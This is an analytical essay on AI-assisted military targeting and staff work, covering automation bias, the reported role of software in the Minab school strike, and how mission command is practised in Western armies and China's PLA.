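The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, and said the program would uphold American legal and ethical obligations. The January strategy had already made one leader accountable for each such project, with monthly reports to the deputy secretary and the chief technology officer. Monthly reports help senior officials keep a project on schedule, but they do not replace an independent check on whether the options are sound. The announcement does not name a tester or a standard, or commit the department to publishing results.

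Officials also said that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. This can be literally true of a system like the brigade's, where the software excludes 840 vehicles and a person approves one. Richard and colleagues warn that an operator's presence does not establish oversight. Agents are opaque, adapt, and pass work to one another, so the operator's understanding of what the system is doing becomes less accurate, and there is less time to step in.

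Outside observers disagree about how well such agents work. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who argues that language models do a fixed amount of computation for each fragment of text and so must fail on tasks that need more. Agents can avoid part of this limit by handing calculations to ordinary software, and Sikka's argument does not show how often a search of intelligence reports would reach it. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, told Defense One that he had seen them do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He worried more about agents that give confident answers but keep no log and have no person responsible for their decisions. A defence intelligence security official outside the program said that many offices were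 building their own agents, that tracking each one's performance was a major challenge, and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

### Pfaff on the work of a headquarters

In *Fighting with Data*, a U.S. Army War College Press monograph, Pfaff (2026) explains why these tools change staff work as well as speeding it up. In an older headquarters, people gather reports, compare them across separate staff sections and build a picture of the battle for the commander. With AI, machines sort the data, flag anomalies, connect signals and suggest explanations. The staff spend less time assembling the picture and more time testing what it means, deciding what matters and judging how much risk to accept. Pfaff watched the U.S. XVIII Airborne Corps experiment with AI targeting over four years. He admits that his description of the older headquarters is a deliberate straw man.

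Pfaff's main example begins with armoured vehicles in a valley. A model flags their formation as odd because it is too spread out for defence and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers in the operations centre suspect a feint, or that the vehicles are protecting something valuable nearby, such as air defences. They adjust the model to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation. Without being prompted, the model also searches earlier reports for a precedent, and it revises its assessment as evidence arrives. Pfaff calls this abductive reasoning, which means reasoning from a surprising observation to a plausible explanation and then testing it. He thinks it matters more in combat than speed does, because commanders often have to act before they can be certain.

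In this story the soldiers supplied the ideas, but they only started asking questions because the model had classed the formation as surprising. If it had classed the formation as routine, nobody would have asked, and the soldiers would have had no reason to think they had missed anything. Pfaff recognises the general danger, writing that AI shapes what people see and notice and how they judge plausibility.

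Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as a vehicle's type, has a right answer, and more data usually helps find it. A mystery, such as what the enemy intends, may stay unresolved however much data arrives. Pfaff would leave most puzzles to machines and mysteries to commanders. The two can look alike on a screen, as with "launcher, 90 per cent" and "attack tonight, 90 per cent", but an officer can check the first against a photograph and the second only by waiting.

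A record of past accuracy is a reasonable basis for trusting software that identifies tanks. It is less useful for judging software that helps with plans, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a coincidence. In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), Pfaff therefore argues for testing command arrangements by "cognitive fit", or how well people, data and software together fit their surroundings. He would assess whether they make the battlefield intelligible, support sound hypotheses and improve through feedback. His argument rests mainly on philosophy and his observations of one corps, so it is more useful for deciding what an army should measure than for showing that AI has improved anyone's decisions.

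### What the experiments found

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises from July 2025 in which officers used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network. The first, on 18 July, was a Pacific war game at the U.S. Army War College for officers learning to serve on a theatre army's staff. Instructors discouraged one team from using AI at the start, but the team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed it. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources, and the players noticed this only 30 minutes into the game. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the first answer anchored the team's thinking, delayed its corrections and nearly made it lose the game.

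In the other exercise, on 1 July, Army strategists on a basic course wrote American policy for a crisis that began with a Chinese cyber attack. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason abductively, because it predicts from past examples and cannot raise a possibility that nothing in the material suggests. This appears to contradict Pfaff, but he attributes abduction to the whole group of people and machines, and in his story the soldiers do the most creative part.

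The Taiwan case is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The students missed the same point as the model, so the exercise cannot distinguish the model's limits from theirs. A single omission by a model released in 2024 also cannot show what all such models are unable to do. The students ended with a much less aggressive policy than Donovan first recommended, which suggests that its answer did not anchor them on that question. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They do not report the number of participants or a measured comparison with a team that worked without AI. Still, officers in their first exercise deferred to a plan after finding its flaw, which is a good reason to run a proper experiment.

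The U.S. Air Force compared people with software more directly in 2025, in trials known as DASH. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them to tasks, worked on simulated problems with and without AI tools. The Air Force reported that in the second trial the software took under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, with a similar error rate. In the third, people took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically sound. The best software was up to 90 per cent faster, and 97 per cent of its options met that standard.

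These results are impressive, though the Air Force compared the best of several programs with a general figure for people. At a similar error rate, generating more options also produces more flawed ones. If one option in ten is flawed, a team that writes three per problem will produce a flawed one for roughly every third problem, while software that writes 90 will produce about nine for every problem, and somebody has to find them. The headline figures do not include how often battle managers accepted a bad recommendation, which is the number a commander most needs.

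*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. The Patriot crews of 2003 are the best-known military case, but controlled studies of officers are scarce. In the largest relevant experiment, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adult civilians in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, first alone and then with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If officers behave in the same way, a short introductory course could make them worse at judging the software's advice.

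### Faster decisions and better ones

Official claims about AI in headquarters mostly concern speed and volume. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House committee that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran "in just weeks" and had shortened targeting timelines. To measure quality as well as output, he would have to report how many targets were what the staff believed them to be, how many civilians died, and whether the strikes achieved their purpose.

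According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had shared the work around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. That left little time on the first day to recheck old files, although the pace does not show how long staffs spent on each target, since they prepare many long before a war. Military Times also cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, but such errors become more dangerous if faster targeting leaves people less time to catch them.

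At a hearing of the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and she cited Ukraine, where AI had cut some decisions from hours to minutes. Her account is plausible, but it does not establish how often such approvals have led to wrongful strikes.

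### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to at least 168, most of them children. The school, which had its own website, stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the same compound. Military Times, citing Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reports that a wall appeared between them sometime between 2013 and 2016.

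An initial military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible for the strike on a school in Iran (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Associated Press (2026) reported in early July that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings. Officials have since told reporters that the full investigation has been nearly complete for months and that senior Pentagon figures want to hold the report until after the November elections (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon says publicly that the investigation continues.

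Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials. Bloomberg reported that investigators blamed faulty intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of the records, in which an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but entered them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which went on listing the site as a military facility. The Los Angeles Times also reported the missed note, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Officials also told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for finalising targets and that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff.

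Officials cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which draws on Bloomberg, say some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true. If the staff thought the software was checking the age of the intelligence and the software had no such task, nobody was checking it. No commander would have decided to drop the check, and the final approval would have looked the same as before.

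Nobody has publicly shown that an AI system chose the school. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported former officials' view that people were at fault, and Military Times adds that they pointed to outdated data that people had fed to Maven. A weaker report, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), cites Bloomberg as finding that Maven recommended the site. David Petraeus, the retired general in its headline, was stating his belief, not the result of an inquiry. Even if a person made the final call, we still wouldn't know what the screen had shown that person.

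Reports also conflict about the role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic that worked with Maven. Military Times describes it as ranking targets and drafting legal justifications, while The New York Times (2026) reports that it helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. No one can establish what any of the software contributed without the system's logs for this target. Legal responsibility does not depend on that contribution. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, and that finding concerns the state that carried out the strike.

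### Keeping the decision real

The commander can ask for a display that includes the options the software rejected, with the reason for each. "Patrol to confirm: excluded, 40 minutes" lets him decide that 40 minutes is acceptable. But the list can include only what the software took into account, and at the War College Donovan had not taken resources into account. Wilcox and Metcalf therefore want officers to think about a problem before they consult the machine. A 2021 experiment outside the armed forces, with 199 people, gives them some support. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that making users answer before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did. Users liked those designs less, so officers in a hurry may try to switch them off.

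The display should also list each target's sources, with the date a person last checked each one. If three reports derive from one old database entry, the display should count them as one source. It should also list the databases the software could not search. The allegations about Minab show why this matters, but a better display might not have helped there, since a tired officer can ignore a date. After the strike, Palantir built tools to recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, according to a source in the Hindustan Times account. Those tools will help only if they have access to records like the analyst's 2019 note.

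Faster staff work does not automatically give the commander longer to think, so his time needs protection. Suppose a launcher will move in 30 minutes. If his staff takes 20 minutes to prepare options, he has ten left to decide. If software prepares them in ten seconds, he has nearly 30, but only if nobody expects the whole decision to take ten seconds. He could set a minimum of, say, ten minutes for any attack near civilians, and let crews defending themselves against missiles act at once. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and no second source, which supports having such a rule but doesn't show how long the minimum should be.

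Recording disagreement is useful only if the record reaches the person who decides. The analyst in the Minab case reportedly wrote down that the site had changed. An objection should be attached to the target, and the system should not let the target go forward until a named officer has answered. There is no published trial of this arrangement in a headquarters, and waiting for an answer could let a real launcher escape. The commander can keep the power to override the objection, provided he enters his name and reason before the strike.

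## Armies with a mission-command tradition

Suppose the brigade's written orders let the lieutenant attack any launcher in open country without asking. In one month she finds 20 of them, and the radio log shows that she asked permission to attack 17 of them. She made the decision alone only three times, though anyone reading only the orders would conclude that the brigade had fully delegated it to her. Perhaps she lacked confidence, or her commander had reprimanded the last officer who attacked without calling him.

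Doctrine is an equally poor guide to whether a whole army practises mission command. Ochs (2020), in *Mission Command: An Exploration of its Issues in Multinational Units*, reviewed the land doctrine of the 29 states then in NATO and found that the vast majority preferred mission command and defined it in similar terms. He contrasts this with a 2004 survey of multinational units, which reported that people "say we do mission command when they don't at all".

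### Six forces compared

| Force | What prompted adoption | Doctrine | Reported practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Defeat in Vietnam | Decentralised execution "appropriate to the situation" | Central control in Iraq and Afghanistan, although units were dispersed |
| **Britain** | A hard-won victory in the Falklands | Decentralised decisions are central to Army doctrine | Heavy procedure, and middle-ranking officers with little experience of mission command (a 1998 account) |
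| **Germany** | Prussia's defeat at Jena | The Army's highest principle of command | Other armies' critics use it as their standard |
| **Israel** | Declining performance in the 1973 war and in Lebanon | Mission command as part of manoeuvre warfare | A gap between theory and practice |
| **Australia** | Army use over the past 50 years, with no single shock | A spectrum from prescriptive command to mission command (joint doctrine, 2024) | Some commanders neglect subordinates, then abruptly take over |
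| **Sweden** | German successes against larger Soviet forces, which Swedish officers noted in 1943 | Mission command as a guiding principle | Officers find it hard to apply, and one battalion used it to defy its own government |

Eitan Shamir compared the American, British and Israeli armies in his book *Transforming Command* (2011). According to Field's *Review Essay*, Shamir follows each army as it decides to adopt the German idea, fits it into its own institutions and tries to use it in combat. All three adopted mission command after a shock and as part of a wider change to manoeuvre warfare, which aims to unbalance an enemy instead of wearing him down. A few committed individuals pushed it through in each army, including William DePuy in the United States, Field Marshal Nigel Bagnall in Britain and Shimon Naveh in Israel.

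Shamir found that no army could copy the German method intact. Each chose the parts that suited its culture, and its institutions then caused daily practice to depart from its written doctrine. The American army had inherited a belief in scientific management, Frederick Taylor's factory methods, and tried to control war through efficient planning. The British army had spent much of its history in small imperial garrisons, far from developments in continental Europe. Ochs writes that both had relied on explicit orders and strict obedience. He quotes a 2012 description of an American headquarters that required three back briefs, in which subordinates explain their plans to a superior, and seven further reviews before it approved "decentralized" execution.

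Shamir's explanation of why armies adopt mission command is less well supported than his account of how they change it. He studied three armies that had all adopted it, so he cannot show that a shock makes adoption more likely. Ochs offers another cause, which is that NATO armies in the 1970s and 1980s needed faster decisions to fight a numerically superior Soviet force. That need would have existed even without Vietnam or the Falklands. Field also points out that Shamir's main history tails off in the 1990s and that Shamir covers later wars in about 25 pages.

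There is less evidence about the German army than its reputation suggests. Under its doctrine, a superior states the objective and provides the forces, time and information needed to achieve it. He restricts the method only to keep units with the same objective from obstructing one another. David Stahel found that the wartime German army mostly controlled its tactical units centrally. Critics of other armies often assume that German units follow the doctrine, and his finding is a reason to test that assumption.

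### Trust in the institution

In *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (The Strategy Bridge, 2019), the American officer Ryan Orsini adds distrust of the Army as an institution to the causes in Shamir's account. He separates this from distrust within a unit, since a lieutenant may trust her brigade commander completely and still doubt that the Army will let either of them act on their own judgement. Orsini gives the example of a chief of staff whose call for less micromanagement meets general approval while detailed tasks keep arriving, so that soldiers learn to discount the doctrine.

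This explains why units in the same army can differ so much. A good commander can protect his subordinates from the institution's habits, but they will face those habits again under his successor. Orsini notes that the Army's 2019 manual explains how to build trust within a unit but offers no equivalent guidance for the institution. He draws on civilian research into trust and on earlier military writing, and offers no measurements from American units.

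### Mission command in NATO headquarters

A multinational headquarters has less control over its officers than a national army does. Mission command was already an important part of NATO's command philosophy, and in 2022 the alliance made it the overarching philosophy. For *Multinational Mission Command*, Sjøgren and Nilsson (2025) interviewed 33 senior NATO leaders about the gap between the new doctrine and operations. They found that NATO commanders lack some of the mechanisms that earlier researchers considered effective for establishing mission command in a national force.

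Education is one likely example. Sjøgren's *Entering the war machine* (2025), a study of a multinational headquarters, notes that member states educate their own officers, so a NATO commander cannot assume that his staff all understand doctrine in the same way. Staff who have little else in common fall back on procedure, which they call "feeding the beast". Sjøgren's earlier *What Military Commanders do and how they do it* (2022) found a similar drift towards mechanical behaviour in 30 interviews with NATO commanders and senior staff.

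Sjøgren and Nilsson recommend that commanders make sure their people read and discuss the doctrine, arrange training in sensible risk-taking, and use simple language. These measures are easy to adopt, and plain wording should help when a Danish colonel writes orders for a Spanish captain. They do less to change incentives, because the captain's next promotion still depends on decisions made in Madrid. Interviews with senior leaders show how delegation looks from above, and a captain in the same headquarters might describe it differently. A lieutenant's radio log would be better evidence than either account.

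### Detailed orders, neglect and disobedience

A general's detailed orders do not necessarily show that his army only pretends to practise mission command, according to *Paying the Mission Command Bill*, an article in the Australian Army's journal. In August 1944 George Patton found his army stuck in a traffic jam at Avranches and directed vehicles himself for 90 minutes. A commander may also give detailed orders for a minefield crossing, or to a subordinate he has only just met.

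The article treats all of this as mission command, on a scale from "detailed" to "guided". The Australian Defence Force's 2024 doctrine instead puts prescriptive command and mission command at opposite ends of a scale. Its wording is more useful for judging an army from outside, because if mission command covers detailed control as well as freedom of action, no behaviour could show that an army had failed to practise it.

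A commander who leaves subordinates alone is not necessarily delegating either. The article quotes Rupert Hoskin, then a lieutenant colonel, who complained in 2011 about commanders who give poor initial guidance and call their absence a virtue. When the subordinate's plan goes wrong, the commander steps in late and takes tight control, which annoys everyone. Hoskin would rather let subordinates make their mistakes in a back brief, where they do no harm.

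Nordic forces have a reputation for independence. Berntsen, in a master's thesis comparing the Norwegian armed forces with the U.S. Army, reports that observers often praise the Norwegians' use of mission command in the Balkans and Afghanistan. The Swedish evidence is more mixed. Nilsson (2021), in *Mission Command in a Modern Military Context*, surveyed Swedish Army officers about the method's usefulness, how they handle failure and the conditions for practising it, and describes the practice as "far from straightforward".

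The best-known Nordic case is Nordbat 2, the Swedish-led UN battalion sent to Bosnia in 1993 and described in the essay *Trigger Happy Autonomous and Disobedient*. Its commander ignored orders that he thought conflicted with protecting civilians. When Stockholm tried to restrain him, he had his radio operator pretend that the link was down. He also gave his own subordinates real freedom to act. Whether this was disciplined initiative depends on whose intent he was supposed to follow, since the UN mandate conflicted with his government's wish to avoid a fight. Such an episode gives a government reason to control its next battalion more closely.

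### Why superiors take decisions back

Political sensitivity is the most defensible reason for a commander to keep decisions from subordinates. The Strategy Bridge describes how a unit can seize an opportunity that fits its original orders without knowing that the wider situation has changed. The danger is greatest when communication is poor and a government can tolerate few mistakes. A commander may be right to keep politically sensitive decisions, provided he says in advance which ones they are.

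Legal review can centralise decisions without anyone intending it. The law of war requires armed forces to make legal advisers available to commanders, but it does not require a lawyer to approve every attack. If a theatre headquarters requires a lawyer to review any strike near a building, and the brigade has one lawyer but the platoon has none, the decision moves to brigade. The brigade could keep some of these decisions with the platoon by having the lawyer help write the platoon commander's limits before the mission.

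Live video lets superiors interfere, as American headquarters did in Iraq and Afghanistan, yet Ochs concludes that modern technology supports mission command in multinational units. These findings are compatible because the same network can serve both purposes. A Dutch company can use a shared digital map to understand its German commander when his English is unclear, and he can use the network to watch and correct the company. A video feed is rarely a good reason in itself to move a decision to a higher level, unlike a border or a scarce missile.

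Career risk is harder to see because nobody writes it into an order. Suppose a successful attack gains the brigade one point and a failed one loses it three. The brigade gains on average if the chance of success is above 75 per cent. For the commander's career, a success may also be worth one point, but a failure that reaches the newspapers may lose him 20. He gains on average only if the chance of success is above 20/21, or about 95 per cent. If the lieutenant's attacks succeed 85 per cent of the time, the brigade should let her make them, but its commander has a private reason to refuse. In the economic models of delegation discussed earlier, the concern is the subordinate's interests, but here the superior's interests distort the choice.

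Scarce resources push decisions up to higher levels of command in peacetime as well as in war. The Strategy Bridge reports that when American budgets were tight in the 1990s and again in the 2010s, the Army planned its training centrally and relied more on digital simulation and compulsory schedules. This saved money but gave officers fewer chances to practise making their own decisions before they had to do so in combat.

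Some of these pressures call for a clearly stated exception, and others for a change in how the army treats its officers. Field summarises Shamir's remedies as education, training and personnel policy, technology used as an aid and not a cure-all, and a clear understanding between soldiers and politicians. Personnel policy matters most for the career problem, because education cannot persuade officers to use their initiative if they see a colleague lose her command over one reasonable mistake.

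### What national policies let machines decide

Under American policy, senior officials approve a type of autonomous weapon, while commanders and operators decide how to use it. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 assigns each review to two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that no system had yet been required to go through the review. Either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or officials had waived the review for any that did.

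The directive does not specify which echelon must approve an individual attack, so superiors could give that authority to the lieutenant or keep it at corps. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the department must provide training and doctrine that let operators understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and the interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators". The April 2026 targeting doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but, according to NDTV, does not supply them.

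Allied governments have mostly set conditions on the weapon too. Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. It also said that any weapon using AI to select and attack targets needed "context-appropriate human involvement". Germany's governing parties rejected lethal autonomous weapons beyond human control in their 2021 coalition agreement. Australia told the UN expert group in 2019 that it controls weapons through a series of steps, from design and legal review to assessment after a mission. None of these positions specifies how senior the officer approving an attack must be.

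Israel did delegate that approval, and its experience shows that an army can practise the delegation it professes and still delegate the wrong decision. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that, hours after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military gave mid-ranking officers authority to approve strikes that each risked killing up to 20 civilians. Software was also helping staffs find targets faster than before. The delegation took senior officers who might have questioned a target out of the approval process when the flow of targets was heaviest.

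### The claim of a Western advantage

Breaking Defense suggests that, because software spreads quickly between countries, America's enduring advantage in using AI might be its culture of decentralised initiative. If so, armies with a mission-command tradition should also find it easier to delegate to machines.

Officers in armies with a mission-command tradition practise stating a purpose, setting limits and leaving the method open, which is roughly what a commander must do before launching an autonomous system. In War on the Rocks, Benjamin Jensen and Maj. Gen. Jake Kwon imagine a soldier giving a swarm an objective, a wider purpose, limits and preferences. The software replies with an estimate of whether the mission can succeed with the forces available. They think this could work if soldier and software share enough reference points, so they want the Army to record decisions from exercises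 and past battles as a "living inventory" for both to learn from. Officers who have watched subordinates make mistakes may also find it easier to accept that a machine will make some.

But mission command also teaches officers to leave details out of orders, which is dangerous with machines. Moltke wanted orders to contain only the essentials because he could rely on trained officers to supply the rest. The drones in the valley marked a lane clear while men carried missiles onto a roof, because nobody had specified what the search was for in terms the drones could use. A staff officer from a centrally controlled army, used to spelling out every contingency, might have written better instructions.

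The trust behind mission command is also hard to extend to software. *Paying the Mission Command Bill* notes that an Australian chief of army has often known his subordinate commanders for more than 25 years, having trained with them, taught them or led them. When a plan fails, a good subordinate asks what her commander would want if he were there and knew what she knows. A record of past decisions would give software some of the information it needs to answer that question, but could not replace years of working together. However, commanders also receive lieutenants they have never met, and a manufacturer can test a drone far more often than an army can test a lieutenant. Commanders may therefore come to trust machines with narrow tasks sooner than they trust new officers.

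Officers with experience of delegation do not always want to delegate more to machines. Ray Ramos's Ranger platoon fought for 27 hours in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his service to argue for human judgement over autonomous weapons. He acknowledges in the title that people also make fatal mistakes, so his case rests on what soldiers can do with judgement, not on their being infallible. One officer's view proves little about his army, but it shows that an officer can believe in junior leaders and still doubt machines.

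The national comparison is also doubtful. Dean Cheng of the U.S. Institute of Peace told Breaking Defense that equating authoritarian rule with an inability to innovate was "highly ahistorical", citing Nazi Germany's rockets and armoured warfare. Alexander Kott, the former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, said he was "not terribly impressed" with American efforts, which he thought were producing ever more expensive and complicated communications systems. Any advantage that comes from practising mission command will not extend to armies that only profess it.

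Nobody appears to have tested the claim by comparing what different armies let similar machines do. The experience of these six forces supports a narrower version. Officers who actually practise mission command are probably better prepared to choose which decisions to delegate and to accept the results, but they will still need to learn to write far more explicit limits. Their tradition is a poor guide to whether their governments will let a lieutenant approve a machine's attack, since political and legal pressure has moved human decisions to higher ranks in the same armies. A force that distrusts its lieutenants may even adopt autonomous weapons more eagerly, because a machine carries out the limits that headquarters wrote without disputing them.

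### Signs of real delegation

Departures from the plan are the most useful thing to count, especially in exercises where the situation changes without warning. Every army praises initiative that succeeds, so an observer should look at officers whose reasonable decisions turned out badly. Interventions by superiors are also worth counting. The U.S. Army Special Warfare Center and School argues that a superior should step in only after checking that everyone understood the original order, or when critical new intelligence changes the situation. Repeated interventions for neither reason suggest that the superior never really delegated the decision.

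| What to check | Real delegation | Delegation on paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Departures from the plan** | Regular, and superiors ask for the reasons afterwards | None, even when the plan no longer fits |
| **Reasonable decisions that fail** | The officer keeps her command | One failure ends her career |
| **Requests for permission** | Rare for decisions the orders delegate | Routine |
| **Planning time** | Subordinates get most of it | Headquarters spends it on briefings and reviews |
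| **Loss of communications** | Units carry on within the intent | Units stop and wait |
| **Scarce assets** | A company has some drones or artillery for a fixed period | Every use needs a request |
| **Machine limits** | The lieutenant can tighten them, and widen them within a stated range | Headquarters loads them and she cannot change them |

To judge whether an army practises mission command, outsiders can often read accident inquiries, exercise reports and promotion lists, though they seldom see radio logs. A fully scripted exercise is no use for this, because it gives nobody a reason to depart from the plan.

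## China: central control and the debate on delegation

In China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), a brigade commander cannot decide alone how much freedom to give a lieutenant, because he shares command with a political commissar, an officer who represents the Chinese Communist Party in the brigade. Western commanders who refuse to delegate are often protecting a scarce missile, a border or their own careers. Chinese commanders have the same reasons, but they must also consider whether delegating would weaken the Party's control over its army.

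### Commanders, commissars and Party committees

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed wing of the Chinese Communist Party rather than of the state. According to a RAND study quoted by Defense News, its "first and primary responsibility" is to keep the Party in power. The Party's Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, commands the whole force. Below it, a Party committee in each large unit makes the important decisions collectively. The commander then directs operations, while the commissar handles political work and personnel. PLA rules let a commander decide alone in an emergency, but he must report to the committee afterwards and accept its verdict.

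Commissars in the PLA are the equals of commanders in every unit above company level, as Wortzel explains in *The PLA and Mission Command* (2024). They validate operational orders, control promotions and awards, and keep files on everyone's political reliability, including the commander's. Wortzel thinks the commissar tends to dominate the partnership. The PLA took the commissar system from the Soviet Red Army, which used commissars to watch former tsarist officers. By the end of the Second World War, Soviet political officers dealt mainly with propaganda and morale, but Chinese commissars have kept their share of command.

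This arrangement makes initiative riskier for a junior officer. A Chinese lieutenant who departs from her orders would have to persuade her commander that she served his intent, as an American lieutenant does, and also satisfy an officer who judges her partly on loyalty and controls her promotion. Units hold sessions in which soldiers confess to both practical and ideological departures from the Party line, so an officer who has attended many of them has good reason to wait for instructions.

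The Central Military Commission has had seven seats since 2017, but most are now vacant. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the joint staff. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) reports that by August the only remaining members were Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career disciplinary official who had never commanded troops in the field. It also cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent holders.

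Xi could fill the commission at a single meeting of the Party's Central Committee. Lim infers that Xi either accepts the damage to readiness to secure loyalty or regards the commission as largely ceremonial, because he and his personal staff already exercise operational authority. In both cases, more decisions depend on Xi, and fewer experienced officers can tell him he is wrong.

### Chinese arguments for and against mission command

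Chinese officers can still argue for delegation in print. In 2022 four of them published an article on the theory of mission command in *China Military Science*, the journal of the academy that advises the Central Military Commission. According to Wortzel, they traced the American version through four stages, beginning with the U.S. Army's 1905 regulations, under which leaders were not to instruct subordinates in how to carry out an order. They admired a 2003 American manual that illustrated the idea with 12 battles, from Arbela in 331 BC to Buna in 1942.

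The four officers also quoted Friedrich Engels, Mao Zedong and Xi, and argued that mission command reflects Marxist dialectical reasoning. Wortzel interprets these passages as a way for the officers to protect themselves from being accused of promoting a Western method. He adds that the officers never asked why the U.S. Army had to keep explaining mission command to its own officers.

Their article did not make mission command official policy. A PLA manual on joint mobile ground operations urges commanders to be flexible but mentions neither mission command nor commander's intent. Wortzel also notes that when Xi calls for innovation, he generally means new weapons and scientific work.

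*How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues, 2026) summarises RAND's October 2025 study of Chinese military writings on mission command. Some PLA researchers expect new technology and large volumes of battlefield data to overwhelm a few senior decision-makers. They want lower levels to make decisions because this would be faster and would let the force keep operating if an enemy damaged its headquarters or cut its communications links. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga told Defense News that advocates promise Beijing both decentralised execution and strong Party control "when it matters".

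This compromise works only if Beijing can specify in advance which decisions matter. The Party treats almost any military failure as a political failure, so it will find few decisions it can safely leave to junior officers.

Other Chinese writers reject mission command on military grounds. In *Mission Command Is Not The Antidote*, a *Modern Ships* magazine article translated by the U.S. Naval War College, Cui (2025) argues that it will not solve the U.S. Navy's communication problems in a Pacific war. He notes that the American fleet has few ships in reserve and a limited capacity to build replacements. He also thinks that a warship's captain and the president could never reach the consensus on targets that strategic strikes require. Cui is writing about American destroyers, but his points about scarce ships and political risk would apply equally to Chinese ones.

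Reports of mission command in practice are patchy. Defense News reports that it has appeared in special forces and in warships operating far from China, where constant supervision is hardest. Chinascope's *PLA Trains Lower-Echelon Commanders in Joint-Operations Leadership* describes an exercise in which a battalion-level commander directed several kinds of force in coordinated strikes. His brigade called such training routine but admitted that its air-landing and assault troops were weakly integrated and that fire-control decisions were poor. The exercise gave a junior commander more units to coordinate, but not necessarily the freedom to choose his own method. War on the Rocks' *The Coming Wave* (2025) finds no evidence that the PLA's experiments with autonomy are widespread, although the article is mainly about a commercial Chinese war game.

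A Harvard dissertation, *China's Command Revolution*, disputes the common view that the PLA is rigid. It argues that the system can, within limits, combine central control with greater initiative, and that Chinese leaders adjust the balance in each domain according to the risks. On this view, giving warships more freedom than nuclear forces need not mean that reform is incomplete. Applying the six questions about which echelon should decide would lead to much the same division.

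### RAND's three futures

Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues expect the PLA to adopt mission command unevenly and incompletely. The Party wants political control, many officers resist delegation, and shared command between commanders and commissars slows decisions. The PLA also tends to micromanage, so front-line units could gain autonomy in name only.

| Future | How command changes | Effect in war | Danger in a crisis |
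|---|---|---|---|
| **Full adoption** | Beijing trusts its officers with more authority | Faster and more adaptable decisions, and less dependence on headquarters | Chinese leaders may feel more confident about using force |
| **Stunted adoption** | Senior leaders favour delegation, but mid-level commanders do not trust their subordinates | Some units perform well and others do not | Units exceed their authority, and Beijing has less control over front-line forces |
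| **Continued centralisation** | The Party puts political control first, and the PLA resists delegation | Brittle command and possibly a weaker will to fight | Slow and poor decisions |

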